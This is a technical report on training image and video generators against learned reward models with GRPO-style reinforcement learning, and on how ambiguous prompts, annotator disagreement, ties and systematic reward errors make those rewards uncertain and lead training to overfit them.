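# Reward uncertainty in the training of image and video generators

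## How is an image or video generator trained against a reward model?

Image and video generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture or a clip. Stable Diffusion and FLUX make images, and HunyuanVideo makes video. Developers first train the network on a huge collection of captioned images or videos. In this stage, called pretraining, the network learns to produce outputs that resemble the collection. A pretrained generator may still make mistakes that users don't want, such as drawing three giraffes when the prompt asks for four, garbling the lettering on a sign or giving a person an extra limb.

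Many developers therefore add a further stage that uses a reward model, a network that scores an output for a given prompt. The score is meant to predict human judgement. The generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score that training maximises is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the quality people want, and it can be wrong.

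### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Engineers blend varying amounts of random noise into real images and train the model to predict the noise they added. To make a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise and uses the model's predictions to remove it over a few dozen steps. The model also receives the prompt as input at each step.

Flow matching is a close relative and the basis of most recent generators. It joins a real image $x_0$ to a noise sample $x_1$ by a straight line,

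$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

and the network $v_\theta$ learns the direction of travel along that line, the velocity $x_1-x_0$, by minimising the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|(x_1-x_0)-v_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\,\right].$$

Generation runs the other way, from noise at $t=1$ to an image at $t=0$, by following the predicted velocity in small steps. These steps numerically solve an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the same starting noise always leads to the same image.

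The two families are derived differently, but *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes both samplers in one form: the next sample is the current one plus the network's output times a step size, after a rescaling in the diffusion case. A training method for one can therefore work for the other. In the dominant design for video, according to *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an encoder compresses the clip in both space and time, a transformer removes noise from the compressed version, and a decoder turns the result back into frames.

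### Denoising as a chain of decisions

Reinforcement learning makes good outputs more probable, so the training algorithm needs each output's current probability. For a diffusion model, nobody can compute this probability exactly, because too many paths lead from noise to the same image.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by treating generation as a sequence of actions, one per denoising step. The method is called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). At each step, the state consists of the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the partly denoised image $x_t$, and the action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The policy is the generator viewed as a distribution over these choices, $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$. With a standard diffusion sampler, this distribution is Gaussian, so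 its density has an exact formula. The reward is zero at every step until the last, when the finished image receives its score $r(x_0,c)$.

DDPO then raises the log-probability of every step in proportion to that final score:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\right].$$

DDPO does not need the gradient of the reward, so any scoring procedure works. Black and colleagues used it to train Stable Diffusion on the file size of the compressed image, on a predictor of aesthetic ratings, and on how closely a vision-language model's description of the image matched the prompt. DDPO did better than the simpler method of fine-tuning the generator on its own samples, weighted by reward. Later methods in this field keep the same decomposition.

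### Teaching a network to score

Most of the reward models in use learn from comparisons. Annotators or users look at two images made from the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links such choices to scores. If the network gives outputs $a$ and $b$ the scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $a$ is

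$$P(a\succ b\mid c)=\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

The model gives two outputs with equal scores the same chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected choices, which raises the preferred output's score relative to the rejected one's. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every output for a given prompt would change no prediction. The comparisons therefore determine the scores of outputs for the same prompt only relative to one another.

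These reward models recur in the literature:

- **ImageReward** predicts overall preference. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had trained annotators rate each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking the set, which gave 136,892 comparisons.
- **PickScore** predicts which image the person who wrote the prompt would choose. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, trained it on 583,747 choices and ties logged by a public web app.
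- **HPSv2** predicts a preference that mixes text match and visual appeal. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, built it by fine-tuning CLIP, a network that measures the similarity of images and texts, on 645,090 choices.
- **HPSv3** covers aesthetics, match to the prompt and overall coherence. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, moved to a larger vision-language model and 1.17 million comparisons, some of them against high-quality photographs.
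- **VideoCLIP-XL** scores how closely a video matches a text. *VideoCLIP-XL* (2024) extends the CLIP approach to long, detailed descriptions.
- **VideoAlign** gives a video three scores, for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. Xue and colleagues used the first two as rewards for HunyuanVideo.

PickScore is trained with a softmax over the two images' scores, which for two options is the same as the Bradley-Terry probability. It adds a rule for ties, setting the target to 50% for each image when a user had no preference. On unseen prompts, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, with half credit when only the prediction or only the user's judgment was a tie. Human experts who had not written the prompts reached 68.0%, and random guessing 56.8%.

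### One step of GRPO

Most of the methods in this report modify Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the DeepSeekMath project proposed for language models in 2024. GRPO is a lighter version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of several attempts instead. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) describes this substitution and its use in image generation.

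One training step begins with a prompt $c$. The current generator, frozen for the moment as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, produces a group of $G$ outputs, and the reward model scores each finished one, giving $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The algorithm then computes each output's advantage, its distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

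Outputs that score above the mean have a positive advantage, so training makes them more probable, and it makes outputs below the mean less probable. Dividing by the spread of a prompt's raw scores puts all prompts on a common scale. All the denoising steps that led to an output share its advantage. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses this by optimising groups of consecutive steps together.

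The update itself works with a ratio of probabilities. For output $i$ at step $t$,

$$\rho_{t,i}(\theta)=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c)}$$

is 1 when the updated generator would take that step exactly as readily as the old one did. Training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{t,i}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{t,i},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right].$$

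The clip limits how much the objective can gain from any one output in a round. For an output with a positive advantage, the objective grows with the ratio until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$ and is flat beyond it. For a negative advantage, it is flat below $1-\varepsilon$. After the update, the algorithm draws a fresh group from the new generator and starts again. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, is optional and penalises distance from a reference model.

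### Putting randomness back into the sampler

GRPO does not work with flow matching without modification. In May 2025, two groups published modified versions that do, Flow-GRPO (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) and DanceGRPO, and these are now the usual starting points.

Using a deterministic ODE sampler with GRPO creates two obstacles. First, the ratio $\rho$ depends on the probability of moving from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, which takes a lot of compute to calculate with such a sampler. Second, GRPO relies on exploration because it learns from differences within a group, but an ODE sampler's outputs vary only with the starting noise.

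Both methods replace the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds a little fresh noise at each step and corrects for it. In Flow-GRPO a step becomes

$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\Big[v_\theta(x_t,t)+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The expression $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise still in the picture. Time runs backwards during generation, so $\Delta t$ is negative and the correction takes out an extra share of that noise while the final term puts new noise in. In the continuous-time limit the two balance: at every noise level, the distribution of images matches the one the original sampler would have produced. And because each step is now a Gaussian, the ratio is quick to compute.

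The amount of noise affects training. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, a noise setting of 0.1 slowed learning, 0.7 worked best, and 1.0 brought no further benefit. Still more noise ruined the images, and the reward fell to zero. Liu and colleagues also made training more than four times faster, with no loss of final reward, by generating rougher training samples in 10 steps instead of 40. The trained model still uses 40 steps when it generates images for users.

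DanceGRPO starts all outputs in a group from the same noise, because separate starting points led to unstable training and reward hacking in video. It trains on only a subset of the denoising steps to save computation. When there are several reward models, it normalises each one's scores within the group and adds up the resulting advantages, since the raw scores are often on different scales. Xue and colleagues describe DDPO as unstable when trained on more than about 100 prompts, though Black and colleagues had used up to 398. Xue and colleagues always train on more than 10,000. With HPS-v2.1, an update of HPSv2, as the only reward, they raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score on that same reward from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.297 for DDPO.

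### The penalty for straying

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen or occasionally updated copy of the generator, usually its state before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the KL penalty charges the generator for that distance. With Gaussian steps it has a simple form. If $\bar{x}_\theta$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{ref}}$ are the mean next images under the two models,

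$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\|\bar{x}_\theta-\bar{x}_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,|\Delta t|},$$

which is proportional to the squared difference between the two networks' velocities.

The two base methods disagree about whether it is worth having. DanceGRPO leaves it out by default, on the grounds that it made little difference to the results. Liu and colleagues found that it made a large one, although training took longer. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks counts, colours and positions, and then judged the images with scores that had played no part in training:

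| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval (trained on) | DeQA image quality | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |

GenEval scores alone did not distinguish the two trained models. When PickScore was the reward, removing the penalty did not lower overall image quality, but the outputs drifted towards a single style and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. This may explain part of the disagreement, because a comparison of average scores would miss a loss of variety.

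### Proxy rewards and held-out metrics

The last three columns of the table are held-out metrics, which are scores used to judge a trained generator but not to train it. Whether a network is held out depends on the experiment. ImageReward is a held-out metric here but is the reward in another study.

A rise in the proxy reward shows that the optimiser works, but not that the images got better. Whether they do can depend on the starting model. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, training on HPS-v2.1 alone raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's GenEval score from 0.421 to 0.521. Training FLUX on the same reward raised its HPS-v2.1 score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered its GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding CLIP similarity as a second reward brought FLUX's GenEval score up to 0.687, though its HPS-v2.1 score was lower than when HPS-v2.1 was the only reward. CLIP similarity also improved, but this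 was not independent evidence because it was part of the reward.

The metrics used to check image quality can be only partly independent of the reward model. Liu and colleagues suspect that image quality held up without the KL penalty in their PickScore runs because PickScore overlaps with the metrics they used to check it. Two networks trained on similar human choices may well make the same errors, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

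### How widely researchers use these methods

Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers on Flow-GRPO and its offshoots since mid-2025 in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*. The papers cover text-to-image and video generation, image editing, image restoration, speech, 3D models and robot control. Much of the work fixes flaws in the basic method, such as giving equal credit to early steps, which settle the layout, and late steps, which refine detail. In *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) divide the history of diffusion models into an era of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and a current era of reinforcement learning. The number of papers reflects research interest but doesn't show how many commercial generators have been trained this way.

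Training video generators takes more computing power than training image generators. Xue and colleagues used 64 H800 graphics processors for text-to-video training, against 8 for the Stable Diffusion models. Li and colleagues report that research on post-training for video has grown rapidly since 2022. They describe four main approaches: preference- and reward-based methods, supervised fine-tuning, self-training with distillation, and control at generation time. They also note that reliable human labels for motion and consistency over time, which images do not need, are scarce and costly, so developers rely instead on proxy metrics and learned evaluators, which may introduce their own biases.

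## Why does one prompt with many valid outputs make a reward uncertain?

A reward model reduces a prompt and an output to a single number, but text and pictures do not match one to one. The prompt "a dog running on a beach" fits a photograph or a watercolour, a close-up or a wide shot, and a dog running towards the camera or away from it. One output can also fit several descriptions. *Learning What to Trust* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short video of a gymnast rotating, which viewers might correctly describe as "doing a gymnastics spin", "performing a turn" or "completing two rounds of rotation".

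*Learning What to Trust* introduces Bayesian Prior-Guided Optimization (BPGO), a variant of GRPO. It starts from the many-to-many relationship between prompts and outputs, which Liu and colleagues argue makes reward models produce noisy, unreliable scores. They assume this and do not measure it. The assumption needs checking, because a prompt could have many valid outputs and still have a perfectly certain reward.

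### When every output is valid

Suppose a generator produces eight outputs that all fit the prompt, and people like them equally. An ideal reward model would give all eight the same score. Any differences that a real reward model reports are errors. Having many valid outputs therefore doesn't create uncertainty by itself. It removes the real differences, so that only the errors are left. (People may also prefer one valid output because it looks better. That difference is real, but it concerns taste and not the prompt.)

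Human labels also become arbitrary when one prompt has many valid outputs. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three annotators compared sets of images from two systems. On some of the prompts where the annotators did not agree at all, both systems had produced relevant images. This was a qualitative observation, with no count of such prompts.

An ideal measure of text match would give an output full marks under every correct description of it. Real scores can change with the wording, even scores that should not depend on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, the paper behind VideoAlign, that a common reward model design can give the same video different visual-quality scores when the prompt changes. Their own model computes the visual and motion scores before it processes the prompt, so the prompt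 cannot affect them.

GRPO is partly protected against this kind of error because it subtracts the mean score of each group. If one wording lowers every score in a group by half a point, the subtraction removes the shift. The shift remains in methods that compare rewards across prompts, such as BPGO.

### When the prompt has several readings

Some prompts mean different things to different people. *Is the Elephant Flying?* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) collects 1,200 ambiguous prompts and lists 4,690 readings of them, almost four per prompt. In "an elephant and a bird flying", the grammar leaves open whether the elephant is flying. "A picture of cricket" could show the insect or the game. "Doctor talking to a nurse" doesn't specify either person's gender. The collection contains ambiguous prompts by design, so it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use.

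Prompts with many valid outputs don't all cause the same problem. Someone who asks for "cricket" usually means either the sport or the insect and will reject the other. For "a doctor and a nurse", the user may accept any combination of genders, in which case the ideal scores are equal. If a reward model scores images with male doctors higher for that prompt, its scores are wrong, and training on them could make the generator's output more biased.

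A standard formula, the law of total variance, separates disagreement about meaning from disagreement about quality. Let $R$ be the score that a randomly chosen person would give output $x$ for prompt $c$, and let $Z$ be that person's reading of the prompt. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x,c)=\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x,c,Z)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_Z\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid x,c,Z]\big).$$

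The first term is the average spread of scores among people who share a reading. The second is the spread between the average scores of the different readings. If a share $p$ of people hold one reading and give the output an average score of $m_1$, and the rest hold another and give it an average score of $m_2$, the second term equals $p(1-p)(m_1-m_2)^2$.

If 60% of people read the prompt "a bat on a table" as meaning the animal and 40% as meaning a baseball bat, and each gives a picture 1 if it fits their reading and 0 if it doesn't, then the second term for a picture of only the animal is $0.6\times0.4\times1^2=0.24$. For a picture with both kinds of bat on the table, everyone gives a 1 and the term is zero. The amount of ambiguity therefore depends on the output as well as the prompt.

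Early generators sometimes drew both meanings of an ambiguous word in one image. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022), 11 of 12 images generated from the prompt "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" showed both meanings of "bat". *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) attributes the same behaviour in Stable Diffusion to CLIP, which encodes an ambiguous word as a sum of its possible meanings. HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP, so its scores may also blend meanings, but these experiments tested generators, not reward models.

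Both terms of the formula count as ambiguity, because they remain however many people label the output. More labels only measure the spread more precisely, but a more detailed prompt can reduce it. Once the prompt specifies the animal, for example, everyone reads it the same way and the second term disappears. Mehrabi and colleagues had a language model ask the user a clarifying question, added the answer to the prompt, and report that the resulting images matched the user's intention better.

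### What a score gap leaves out

Now suppose annotators see two pictures for "a bat on a table", one of the animal and one of the baseball bat, and 60% choose the animal. Bradley-Terry training looks for the score gap that predicts this share:

$$r_{\text{animal}}-r_{\text{baseball}}=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx0.41.$$

Two very different populations would lead to this gap. In one, 60% of people always choose the animal and 40% always choose the baseball bat. In the other, each person would choose the animal six times out of ten. If each person labels the pair only once, both populations produce the same data, and labels from more people won't distinguish them.

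Asking the same person twice would distinguish a population split 60/40 into firm camps from one in which everyone mildly prefers the same output, choosing it 60% of the time. People in firm camps always repeat their choice, while people with a mild inclination repeat theirs only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. Most studies report agreement between different people, which is 52% in both populations.

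The distinction matters once a generator trains on the score, because a generator that maximises this reward will draw the animal every time. That does little harm if everyone has only a mild preference, but if users split into two groups with firm preferences, four in ten get the wrong object. A gap of 0.41 could also come from two pictures of the same animal, one slightly better lit.

### When the output is unlike the training data

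Reward models also have to score outputs that differ from anything in their training data. The score then depends on how the network extrapolates, and two networks trained on the same labels may extrapolate differently. This model uncertainty adds to the two terms in the variance formula, and labels for the unfamiliar kind of output would reduce it.

In the VideoAlign study, Liu and colleagues tested VideoScore, a reward model trained mainly on clips from early video generators. On pairs of early clips where people had a preference, VideoScore picked the preferred one 71.7% of the time. On pairs from modern generators, its accuracy was 50.2%, no better than guessing. Modern clips may be harder to tell apart, but that can't explain the whole drop, because VisionReward, whose training data included videos from some newer generators, fell only from 72.4% to 67.6%. The VideoAlign model has a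 similar limitation with early clips. They looked and moved so differently from its training videos that Liu and colleagues used only its text-alignment score for them.

### How often people agree

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues measured how often judges chose the same image from a pair, using 778 pairs from 40 prompts. Two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time and two researchers 71.2%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. ImageReward's choices matched the annotators' 65.3% of the time.

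The 65.3% agreement rate between annotators doesn't show whether the model has reached the human limit or still has a lot of room to improve. We can assume for simplicity that annotators are interchangeable. If every pair of outputs divides people in the same proportion, 65.3% agreement implies a split of about 78 to 22. A perfect model would always pick the majority's favourite and match a random annotator about 78% of the time. But if people are unanimous on 31% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, agreement is also about 65%, and no model can match a random annotator more often than that.

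Increasing ImageReward's training set from about 1,000 prompts to 8,000 raised its accuracy on a separate test set only from 63.1% to 65.1%. Switching from CLIP to another pretrained network, BLIP, raised accuracy by about as much with the same amount of training data, so some of the remaining error came from the model and not from disagreement among people.

Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair for HPSv3. They report average agreement among annotators of 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for the dataset behind HPSv2. Twenty professional artists reached 80% on a set of 600 pairs. Apart from choices made by Midjourney users, HPSv3 was trained only on pairs with an inter-annotator confidence above 95%. This filter gives cleaner labels but removes most of the evidence that people disagree. The model then has to extrapolate from uncontested pairs when it scores a contested one, so filtering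 may turn ambiguity into model uncertainty.

The higher convergence may also reflect easier comparisons, since some of the new pairs consist of a generated image and a high-quality photograph. Wu and colleagues found that people agreed less when the two generators were similar in quality. In GRPO, all the outputs in a group come from the same generator and the same prompt, so they are probably closer in quality than the pairs in most preference datasets. VideoAlign's dataset, for example, always pairs videos from two different generators. Published agreement rates therefore probably overstate how much people would agree on the comparisons GRPO makes.

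Absolute ratings produce even less exact agreement. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three annotators gave the same score on a five-point scale for only about 25% of images, although their scores were within one point of each other for about 85%. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators were unanimous on 42.4% of pairs when they could choose either image or a tie, but gave identical scores to only 5.7% of images. Part of this difference arises because a five-point scale offers more ways to disagree.

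### How much of the disagreement comes from the prompt?

Agreement varies with the kind of prompt. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* reports a kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.57 for captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 0.33 for a dataset called Prompts. In *What You See is What You Read?* (2023), agreement also differed between datasets, even though annotators only had to say whether an image matched its text. It was lowest for DrawBench, a set of prompts written to challenge generators.

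Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, removed the prompts that people found hard to judge. Some required special knowledge, such as "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf", which is difficult for anyone who has never seen the Scottish soft drink. Others were subjective, such as "a futuristic sculpture". The researchers kept the prompts on which annotators had agreed when judging images one at a time, which left 531 of roughly 1,000 prompts in one set and 725 of roughly 1,000 in the other.

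Wiles and colleagues then found that removing the difficult prompts hardly improved agreement on side-by-side comparisons, which had played no part in the selection. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on a similar scale to kappa, rose from 0.45 to 0.47 in the first set and from 0.49 to 0.54 in the second. They asked only about the match between text and image, so differences in aesthetic taste would add further disagreement. The results suggest that close calls between similar images contribute more to noisy rewards than ambiguous wording does.

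### Ties

Many preference datasets force annotators to pick a winner. VideoAlign's annotators could also call a tie on each of the model's three scores. Liu and colleagues don't state how often annotators called ties on the test set, but readers can work it out from one of the published results.

As a baseline, the researchers gave every video a random score and counted a pair as a tie when its scores differed by less than a threshold, which they set to maximize accuracy. The random scores reached 59.1% accuracy on motion quality. Random scores pick the right winner only half the time, so they can exceed 50% only if every pair is called a tie. About 59% of the motion comparisons must therefore have been ties. The same reasoning suggests that about 47% of the visual quality comparisons were ties.

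Ordinary Bradley-Terry training has no outcome for a tie. Liu and colleagues found that it often gave tied videos clearly different scores, as if people had preferred one of them. *Reward Lightning* (2026) makes the same criticism and adopts the same remedy, an extended model with a third outcome. If $\Delta=r_a-r_b$ is the score gap, the extended model uses

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-\Delta}},\qquad P(b\succ a)=\frac{1}{1+\theta e^{\Delta}},$$

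and assigns the remaining probability to a tie. The constant $\theta$ controls how common ties are, and $\theta=1$ gives back the ordinary model. Liu and colleagues set it to 5. Two videos with equal scores then have a two-thirds chance of a tie, and each has a one-sixth chance of winning.

On their benchmark of modern videos, the change had these effects on accuracy:

| | Ties included: ordinary | Ties included: extended | Ties excluded: ordinary | Ties excluded: extended |
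|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 52.3% | 60.5% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Motion quality | 59.4% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Text alignment | 53.1% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 72.1% |

For motion quality, the ordinary model did barely better than calling everything a tie. The extended model was clearly better than the ordinary one for visual and motion quality, but hardly better for text alignment, where differences in how people read the prompt should matter most.

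A tie label can distinguish indifference from division, because people who don't care which bat they get will call a tie, while two equal camps with firm preferences never will. But the model extended to allow ties still gives each output only one score. For two equal camps, its best fit is to score both outputs equally, and it then predicts ties that nobody reports.

### Reward models that change their criteria

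If people judge different prompts by different standards, a single fixed scoring rule will misjudge the outputs for some prompts. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of PickScore, HPSv3, VideoAlign and others in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*. Their model, UnifiedReward-Flex, writes a comparison of two outputs. For images, it starts from three fixed headings (match to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics) and chooses detailed criteria under each to suit the prompt. It can also add headings, such as physical plausibility for a video with a lot of bodily contact.

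Wang and colleagues report that UnifiedReward-Flex judged images and videos better than other strong reward models did, and that generators trained with it improved. These results fit the idea that standards vary from prompt to prompt, but UnifiedReward-Flex also learned from the written reasoning of a more powerful commercial system, which could account for some of the gain.

The model adapts to the prompt and the content, not to the individual user, despite the word "personalized". Its training data has one preferred output per pair, so for "a bat on a table" it would still have to pick the same output for everyone. PickScore's tests are more direct evidence that preferences differ between people, since even human experts often failed to predict the prompt writer's choice.

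### What video adds

A video prompt leaves more details open than an image prompt because it rarely specifies when things happen, how fast or how often. "Performing a turn" fits a gymnast who rotates once or three times, at the start of the clip or at the end. "Completing two rounds of rotation" rules out both counts. A more detailed caption makes fewer outputs valid and gives the reward model more to check, but it also creates more ways for a video to be partly right, and people then have to decide which mistake is worse.

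Written guidelines don't settle which of two valid outputs is better. VideoAlign's guidelines for text alignment cover the subject, its actions, the surroundings, the style and the camera movement. If one video gets the action right and another the camera movement, two careful annotators can disagree about which matches the prompt better. Under the guidelines for motion quality, a video should be stable and have clear movement, but a nearly motionless clip is stable and lacks clear movement. Three people judged each pair, and when they disagreed, a reviewer decided the final label. The reward model is trained on that label, which doesn't record the disagreement.

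Reward models may also miss things that people can see. VideoAlign samples two frames per second. A gymnast can complete a rotation within the span of a few sampled frames, so those frames may not show whether she turned once or twice, even though someone watching the whole clip can tell. Resolving this ambiguity would require giving the reward model more frames, not collecting more preference labels.

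## How do policy updates overfit an uncertain reward?

GRPO trains on advantages, which it computes by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This discards the scale of the rewards. Suppose four images for one prompt receive rewards of 0.271, 0.270, 0.269 and 0.270. The mean is 0.270 and the standard deviation is about 0.0007, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. If four images for another prompt receive 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.28, but the advantages are the same.

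A difference of 0.001 in the first group could come from a few pixels in the background, while the scores in the second group may reflect a real success and a real failure. GRPO nevertheless pushes the generator towards the top image and away from the bottom one equally hard in both groups.

### Near-ties count as much as clear results

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this problem the illusory advantage. They report that HPSv2 and UnifiedReward, another learned reward model, often give almost identical scores to similar images from the same prompt. They also show that the gradient contains the factor $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and conclude that updates grow as $\sigma$ shrinks. That would hold only if the gaps between rewards stayed fixed, but they shrink along with $\sigma$. The squared advantages in any group with unequal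 rewards average exactly 1, so a group of near-ties has the same influence as a group with clear differences.

The problem arises only when the reward can take many values. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses rewards of 0 or 1, such as a checker's verdict on a mathematical answer. If a share $p$ of the group passes, then $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the average update equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the directions that favour passing and failing outputs. A group of 16 with one failure has $\sigma\approx0.24$, and an evenly split group has $\sigma=0.5$, so lopsided groups have less weight even after the division. Learned reward models give continuous scores, so they can produce a gap of 0.001, which is impossible with a pass/fail reward.

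*ExploreNet* (2026) tests how the spread of rewards affects learning. For each prompt, the researchers generated 16 images and trained on eight of them, chosen for the smallest spread, for the largest spread, or at random. Everything else stayed the same, and the groups with the largest spread led to the fastest learning. This fits the idea that near-ties carry little useful information. But fast learning doesn't guarantee better images, because a large scoring error on one image can also give a group a large spread.

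### How much of an advantage is error?

A simple model shows how much of an advantage reflects quality. Write the reward of output $i$ as $r_i=q_i+e_i$, where $q_i$ is its true quality and $e_i$ is the reward model's error. Suppose that, among the outputs for one prompt, quality has standard deviation $s$, the error has standard deviation $n$, and the two are independent. The variance of the reward is then $s^2+n^2$ and its covariance with quality is $s^2$, so

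$$\operatorname{corr}(r,q)=\frac{s^2}{s\sqrt{s^2+n^2}}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+n^2}}.$$

The advantage has the same correlation as the reward, apart from chance variation in small groups, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number don't change a correlation.

If the outputs differ clearly, with $s=0.1$ and $n=0.03$, the correlation is about 0.96. If they are nearly equal in quality, with $s=0.01$ and the same $n$, the correlation falls to about 0.32, and quality accounts for a tenth of the variance in the advantages. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the reward model would rank two outputs correctly about 91% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

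Prompts with many equally good outputs resemble the second case. Other prompts may come to resemble it during training, because as the generator learns to avoid its worst mistakes, its outputs differ less in quality, while the reward model's errors may stay just as large.

Without the division by $\sigma$, a group's influence would be proportional to its spread of rewards, but the correlation of 0.32 would not improve. The nearly equal outputs have a spread of about 0.032 and the clearly different ones 0.104, so the first group would have about a third of the influence of the second. But large errors also widen the spread. A group with $s=0.01$ and $n=0.1$ has a spread of about 0.10 and a correlation with quality of only 0.10, yet it would have almost as much influence as the group with a correlation of 0.96.

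### Random and systematic error

A correlation of 0.32 doesn't rule out useful training, because training averages over many thousands of outputs and random errors tend to cancel. They can cancel only across different images, though, because a reward network is usually deterministic. It gives the same image and prompt the same score every time, so its error on that image, $e(x)$, is fixed, and scoring the image again doesn't reduce it.

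Whether they do depends on what causes them. The gradient of the average reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x)]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[q(x)]+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[e(x)].$$

The second part points in the direction that increases the average error fastest. It is zero only if small changes to the generator leave the average error unchanged. Errors that depend on incidental details leave it close to zero, because they are unrelated to anything the generator can change consistently. But if the reward model overrates saturated colours, saturating the colours increases the reward, and successive updates push the generator in that direction.

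Suppose a generator uses two equally good styles, and the reward model's errors on individual images are random with a standard deviation of 0.03. With 450 images in each style, the two average scores would typically differ by about 0.002, and more images would reduce the difference. If the reward model also overrates one style by 0.01, generating more images would not remove that bias.

*CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) studies a reward with a systematic error of this kind. The reward is the generator's own confidence, measured by adding noise to a finished image and testing how accurately the generator can identify that noise. Simple images are easier to denoise, whether or not they match the prompt. Among images for the same GenEval prompt, confidence correlated at −0.75 with complexity, measured by compressed file size. Confidence was higher for the better image in only 48% of pairs.

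Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward. The GenEval score fell from 0.687 to 0.474, and text-rendering accuracy fell from 0.626 to 0.446. The images also became simpler, with their average file size on GenEval prompts falling from 334 KiB to 213 KiB.

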